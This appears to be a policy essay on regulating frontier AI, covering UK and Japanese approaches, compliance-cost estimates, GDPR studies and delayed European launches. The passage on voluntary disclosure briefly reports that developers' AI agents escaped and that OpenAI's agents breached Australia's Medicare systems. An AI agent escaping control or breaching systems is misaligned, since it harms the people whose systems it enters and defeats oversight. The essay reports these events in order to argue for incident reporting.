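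Two early disputes show how Japan's government uses its influence. In October 2025 it asked OpenAI not to infringe copyright after users of the video generator Sora 2 made clips that closely resembled Japanese anime, and the digital minister suggested that the government might invoke the Act if OpenAI did not respond. OpenAI promised rightsholders more control, but American studios were making the same complaint. In January 2026 the Cabinet Office asked X to stop Grok from making sexual images of real people, and the minister responsible, Kimi Onoda, said the government would consider every option, including legal measures. X restricted the feature that month, but Ofcom, which had the power to fine X, was already investigating it, so it is hard to attribute much of the result to Japan's request.

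### What waiting is worth

The economic case for waiting is that a government can avoid paying for a useless rule. Take an invented duty that costs developers £40 million a year. It prevents £100 million of harm a year if a suspected hazard is real, and nothing if it isn't. The chance that the hazard is real is 30%. The expected yearly benefit is:

legislating at once: 0.3 × £100 million − £40 million = −£10 million

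legislating only once the hazard is confirmed: 0.3 × (£100 million − £40 million) = £18 million

Waiting is clearly better here, but this result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the harm is moderate. If the duty would prevent £1 billion of harm a year, legislating at once is worth £260 million a year, and each year of delay loses that amount. The second is that the government finds out whether the hazard is real while it waits. If it learns nothing, it faces the same choice a year later with the same odds.

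The government relies on developers to share information voluntarily, and their record is mixed. Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI and its American counterpart test new models before release in late 2024, as promised. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. Most did, but some missed the deadline, and xAI had only a draft. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google denied this, and no authority was responsible for settling the dispute.

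Voluntary disclosure is less reliable for incidents, because a company that reports one damages its own reputation. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their escaped agents in July 2026. But when OpenAI's agents breached Australia's Medicare systems, the Australian prime minister complained that the company had taken far too long to reveal it, according to coverage that Woollacott links to. Narayan called a similar attack on the UK "likely, if not inevitable". Britain has therefore learned a good deal about what models can do in tests, but it has much less assurance of hearing promptly when something goes wrong. A narrow duty to report incidents would supply the evidence that the government was waiting for when it published the white paper.

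### Access, investment and the uncertainty of a later law

Reynolds's argument is more about Britain's dependence on American companies than about evidence. Britain has no leading general-purpose developer of its own, and he fears that a British law would lead American companies to withhold their newest models. Constantin adds that officials worry AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the government sets up a new regulator. Access matters for defence as well as growth, since two government pilot schemes had already used frontier models to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in official systems.

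Light regulation has not secured full access, though the fear is reasonable. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain had no law on models, so its 7% must have other causes, and the same causes probably account for part of the EU's figure. The power to compel developers has not ended cooperation in the EU, where OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before they told the public. Britain is a smaller market and has less leverage, but Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in the country.

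The weakest argument for waiting as the UK has done is that it attracts investment. Investors can plan around a strict law or a credible promise of no law. But since July 2024 British ministers have promised binding rules, postponed them, hinted at new powers, tabled a clause whose scope depends on later regulations, and rejected a law on frontier AI. A company deciding in December 2026 whether to build a safety-testing team in London cannot tell which position will hold in two years. Japan's approach protects the public less than a binding law would, but a company can at least read the Act and see what the government expects.

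## What the evidence says about the cost to innovation

Companies that warn about the cost of AI rules have rarely given figures. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more than 160 executives from firms such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus told EU legislators in an open letter that the AI Act could bring significant compliance costs and disproportionate liability. Amazon's technology chief, Werner Vogels, compared the Act to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, which he considers too complicated.

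The few available estimates suggest that documentation and testing cost very little compared with building a leading model. Rules might do more damage indirectly, by causing delays, creating uncertainty or discouraging people from starting companies. These effects are harder to measure, and the best studies of them concern other laws.

### What compliance costs a developer

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimates how much an early version of the Act's duties would have added to a developer's costs. It assumes that each model needs five extra staff at San Francisco salaries, for four months if the model is trained with 10^25 FLOP and a little over five months if it is trained with 10^26. It then adds the costs of an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system.

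| Training compute | Internal tests | Outside evaluation | Documents and quality management | Total | Share of investment in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | €483,000 | €138,000 | €360,000 | €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €644,000 | €410,000 | €360,000 | €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The percentages are low partly because the investment includes the full price of chips that the developer can reuse for its next model. For GPT-4, The Future Society puts the investment at €457 million. The training run alone cost about $41 million, according to an Epoch AI estimate in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Compliance would have cost roughly €1 million, which is 0.22% of the investment but 2% to 3% of the cost of the training run.

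The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, calls its estimate back-of-the-envelope. The estimate covers the European Parliament's June 2023 draft, not the final Act, and leaves out security against theft, which could well be the most expensive duty. But even if the estimate is far too low, the conclusion would not change much. At ten times the estimated cost, a developer training a model with 10^26 FLOP would spend 0.7% of its investment on compliance, and one using 10^25 FLOP would spend 4.2%. The 4.2% share might matter to a challenger with little money to spare.

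Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, reached a similar view of the EU's code of practice in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. He judged that big companies could mostly meet even the code's most intensive requirements, though he had other criticisms of the draft.

Reporting alone should cost less. Under Biden's executive order, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring quarterly reports from companies with models trained with more than 10^26 operations or with very large computing clusters (Federal Register, 2024). It estimated that at most 15 companies qualified and that they would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) calculates that this is 333 hours per company. At $100 an hour, about what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, each company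 would pay about $33,000 a year.

Three industry groups told the department that its estimate was much too low, and one technology executive suggested a cost of up to $815,500 a year. Even that is less than 0.1% of the $1 billion that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected it to cost to train a frontier model in 2024. There is reason to distrust official estimates. Rinehart cites a review of 200 of them by federal auditors, who found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours. He instead asked three chatbots to act as a compliance officer and got estimates of between 280 and 1,140 hours, but this evidence is not much stronger.

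The much larger figures that people often quote concern other duties. Germany's statistics office estimated that a high-risk AI system would cost about $600,000 to bring into compliance and $100,000 a year after that, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Those duties fall on companies that make or use AI for purposes such as hiring, many of them far smaller than a model developer. The two sets of estimates overlap in one place, because The Future Society based its €360,000 estimate for documents and quality management on the European Commission's figures for high-risk systems.

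The number of companies covered also makes an enormous difference to the total. California's economists expected a new privacy rule on risk assessments to take each business 120 hours in the first year. If all 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy law had to comply, they would spend:

120 × 52,326 ≈ 6.3 million hours

That is more than 1,200 times the Commerce Department's estimate for frontier developers, although the rule asks less of each company.

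None of these figures includes the cost of delay. Suppose a developer expects a new model to earn €60 million a month, and extra tests delay its release by two weeks. If rivals take those sales, the developer loses about €30 million, some 20 times the estimated compliance cost at 10^26 FLOP. A developer that can run the tests while it finishes other work loses no sales. Researchers therefore can't estimate the full cost of the duties from the direct cost alone, and have to look at what companies and investors do when a law changes.

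### GDPR and venture capital

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States before and after GDPR became enforceable in May 2018. It used a method called difference-in-differences, which uses the American trend to estimate what would have happened in the EU without the law. For example, if American deals rose 10%, from 200 to 220 a month, the method assumes EU deals would also have risen 10%, from 100 to 110. If there were only 99 EU deals, the estimated effect of the law would be a 10% fall.

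The first version of the study covered only about four months under GDPR and found 17.6% fewer deals a week. The published version used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1% fewer deals a month, as INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021) reports. Deals fell 30.3% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied most on data. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

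These effects are measured relative to the United States, so they probably exaggerate Europe's loss somewhat. If an American investor backs a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, the European count falls and the American benchmark rises. A follow-up paper, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025), suggests that American investors did pull back. The number of EU deals they led fell by 20.63%. The number led by EU investors fell by 12.98%, but that drop was not statistically significant. American investors also joined more deals led by Europeans, which made up for part of the decline.

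The GDPR result doesn't transfer easily to developers of the largest models. GDPR applies to almost any company that handles Europeans' personal data, and it hurt the youngest companies most. Rules triggered by a compute threshold apply to the developers with the most resources, as Erben and colleagues point out.

The study is more useful as a warning about the risks to companies that build on other people's models. Jia and colleagues think uncertainty was part of the problem. Start-ups relied on large platforms to show them how to comply, and many platforms announced their plans only around the day the law took effect. The EU came close to repeating this with AI when it published the code of practice about three weeks before the duties for model providers began to apply. That left start-ups very little time to find out what their suppliers would disclose.

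### GDPR and apps

A second study reports much larger damage, but its design is weaker. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps on Google Play from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when GDPR took effect, and the rate of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as much, so some of the missing apps would have found users. Janßen and colleagues use an economic model of the market to estimate that consumers would lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps in the long run. They also found that apps intruded less on users' privacy after GDPR, though this partly continued an earlier trend.

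GDPR applies to any app with users in the EU, wherever its developer is based, so the study has no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google had caused much of the fall. In December 2017 Google announced that it would remove outdated apps, and it had begun to improve its automatic checks for poor ones. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in a single day in March 2018, two months before GDPR took effect. Apple's store, which had always removed old apps, had no similar drop.

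In a survey of 650 German developers by Janßen and colleagues, one in seven had removed an app because of GDPR's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. But the claim that GDPR removed a third of all apps is not safe to repeat, because Google was clearing out apps at the same time. The study's main lesson for general-purpose models is that a company's own decisions can look like the effect of a law that arrives at the same time. The same confusion could arise if a developer retired its old models in the month a new duty began.

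### French companies with 49 employees

Neither GDPR study can show whether companies hold back to avoid crossing a legal threshold. French labour law offers a better test, because a company with 50 employees must set up a works council with its own budget, create a health and safety committee and take on other duties that a company with 49 does not have. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examined how often companies of each size produced patented inventions.

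The share of companies that innovated dropped sharply just below 50 employees. That drop could have had other causes, so the study also looked at how companies responded when demand for their exports grew for reasons outside their control. Most innovated more, but those just below the 50-employee threshold responded much less. Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate that the rules act like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. The 5.7% estimate depends more on the model's assumptions than the drop at the threshold does.

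A developer could stop training at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP to stay out of the EU's stricter tier, and might well do so if it had planned to use only slightly more. A company that wants to build one of the best models in the world has much less reason to, because it would have to give up most of its compute to save a few million euros. California's revenue threshold is even less likely to hold companies back, since few would turn away customers to keep their revenue below $500 million.

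The French rules discouraged minor inventions but not major ones, apparently because a company that expects to cross the threshold prefers to cross it by a wide margin. They also pushed invention towards labour-saving machines. A compute threshold might similarly discourage modest models just above the line and encourage research into using computation more efficiently. That research would be useful to industry, but it would make the threshold a worse guide to what a model can do.

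### Studies that found benefits

Some research finds that regulation prompts innovation. The best-known argument is Michael Porter's, that strict environmental rules can push companies to find better ways to work. However, Jia, Jin and Wagman note that Jaffe and Palmer found little evidence in 1997 that an industry's patents were related to its compliance costs. Aghion and colleagues cite a study which found that laws against unfair dismissal increased innovation in American states, perhaps because employees put more effort into new ideas when their employer could not threaten to sack them and keep the benefit. Another team studied the same laws and found lower productivity. The results depend so much on the rule and the research method that nobody can predict the effect of a new law from a general claim about regulation.

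EU legislators claimed that rules build trust and that trust leads people to adopt AI. No study seems to have tested this directly for duties on model developers, and the closest research, on privacy, has mixed results. In a randomised experiment by the economist Catherine Tucker, a website gave its users more control over their personal information, and they became more likely to click on personalised advertisements. Advertisers used the data as before, so the users' sense of control must have made the difference. But Tucker and Amalia Miller found that American hospitals were slower to adopt electronic medical records in states whose privacy laws restricted the release of patients' information.

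Both results are plausible for AI. A bank may be more willing to buy a model that outsiders have tested, but less willing if buying it brings new duties. The website experiment also suggests a danger for regulators, because people may trust a product more after a change that doesn't make it safer.

### Products that reached Europe late

Delayed launches are the most visible evidence that European rules hold back innovation, but most of the prominent cases involved laws other than the AI Act.

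| Product | What happened in Europe | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in spring 2023 | Data protection |
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in the US and UK in March 2023, in the EU in July | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | Launch paused in June 2024, went ahead in March 2025 | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Launched in the US in October 2024, in the EU at the end of March 2025 | Competition |
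| Meta's Llama models that can process images | Withheld from EU companies and residents from September 2024 | Mainly data protection |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Launched in the US in December 2024, in the EU and UK in February 2025 | No specific law named |

Data protection authorities acted directly in some of these cases. Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and Ireland's asked Meta to hold off training on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for the largest platforms, saying the law might force it to weaken its users' privacy. A company in dispute with a regulator has an obvious interest in blaming the rules for a delay, so its explanation doesn't prove that the rules caused the delay.

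Every product in the table was already late when the AI Act's duties for model providers began to apply in August 2025. Companies may have held some back in anticipation, but the duties themselves cannot have been the legal obstacle. Sora was also just as late in Britain, which had no law on AI models.

Britain kept GDPR's main rules after it left the EU, so data protection could also explain many of the delays that the Centre for the Governance of AI found in both places. The share of releases that were delayed or withheld was only four percentage points higher in the EU than in Britain, and that difference includes any effects of the Digital Markets Act, the AI Act, translation and companies' own priorities.

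### Investment since the duties began

Investment figures are too erratic to show an effect of regulation so far. *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026) reports that IT infrastructure accounted for 65% of European venture capital for AI in 2025. Most of that infrastructure investment came from investors in a single country, and the share for the EU's 27 members alone was 28%. EU investment in IT infrastructure did not recover beyond its 2021 level. Worldwide, very large deals made up about 73% of the value of AI investment.

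When a few deals make up most of a year's investment, one company's decision to raise money in March instead of December can turn a good year into a bad one. The duties for model providers applied only for the last five months of 2025, and breaking them did not yet carry fines. Even a large rise or fall in EU investment that year would not have shown that the AI Act was responsible.

### What a sound test would need

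There are too few AI models to measure the cost to innovation reliably by comparing those just above a compute threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be alike in most respects except which rules apply, but only some of the roughly 30 models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 would be close to the threshold.

Suppose that researchers find five models on each side and record how many days after its American launch each one reached Europe. If the delays typically vary by about 60 days from one model to another, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is:

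60 × √(1/5 + 1/5) ≈ 38 days

The researchers could be confident of an effect only if it were about twice that, or 76 days. With 50 models on each side, they could detect an effect of about 24 days. Developers also know roughly where the threshold is and can choose which side to be on, so the two groups may not be alike. They might cluster just below it, as the French companies did, and that would itself be good evidence that the duties influence what they build.

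A better design would use all the models and compare how the delay changed. In this invented example, the duties apply only to the larger models:

| | Average delay before August 2025 | Average delay after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP | 20 days | 50 days | +30 days |
| Models below 10^25 FLOP | 20 days | 30 days | +10 days |

The delay grew by 10 days even for models without the stricter duties, perhaps because data protection authorities became more demanding. The other 20 days are the estimated effect of the stricter tier. The researchers would have to leave out Google, Meta and other companies that also face the Digital Markets Act, because they make many of the largest models and competition law could account for their delays. The researchers would also miss models that developers decided not to build or never released anywhere. Kumar and Manning warn that rules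 could make releasing models above a threshold less attractive.

American state laws are less useful for this purpose, even though they take effect at different times, because people in every state normally use the same model.

The best opportunity to measure the effect on innovation may come if the Commission raises its threshold to 10^26 FLOP. Models between the old and new thresholds would then lose their stricter duties on a known date, while those above would keep them. Researchers could see whether developers in the first group launched sooner in Europe, spent less on compliance or began to train more models of that size. They could also check whether those developers did fewer safety tests, which matters as much as any savings. The Commission would have to start collecting launch dates, compliance costs and test records before it changes the threshold to make this comparison possible.
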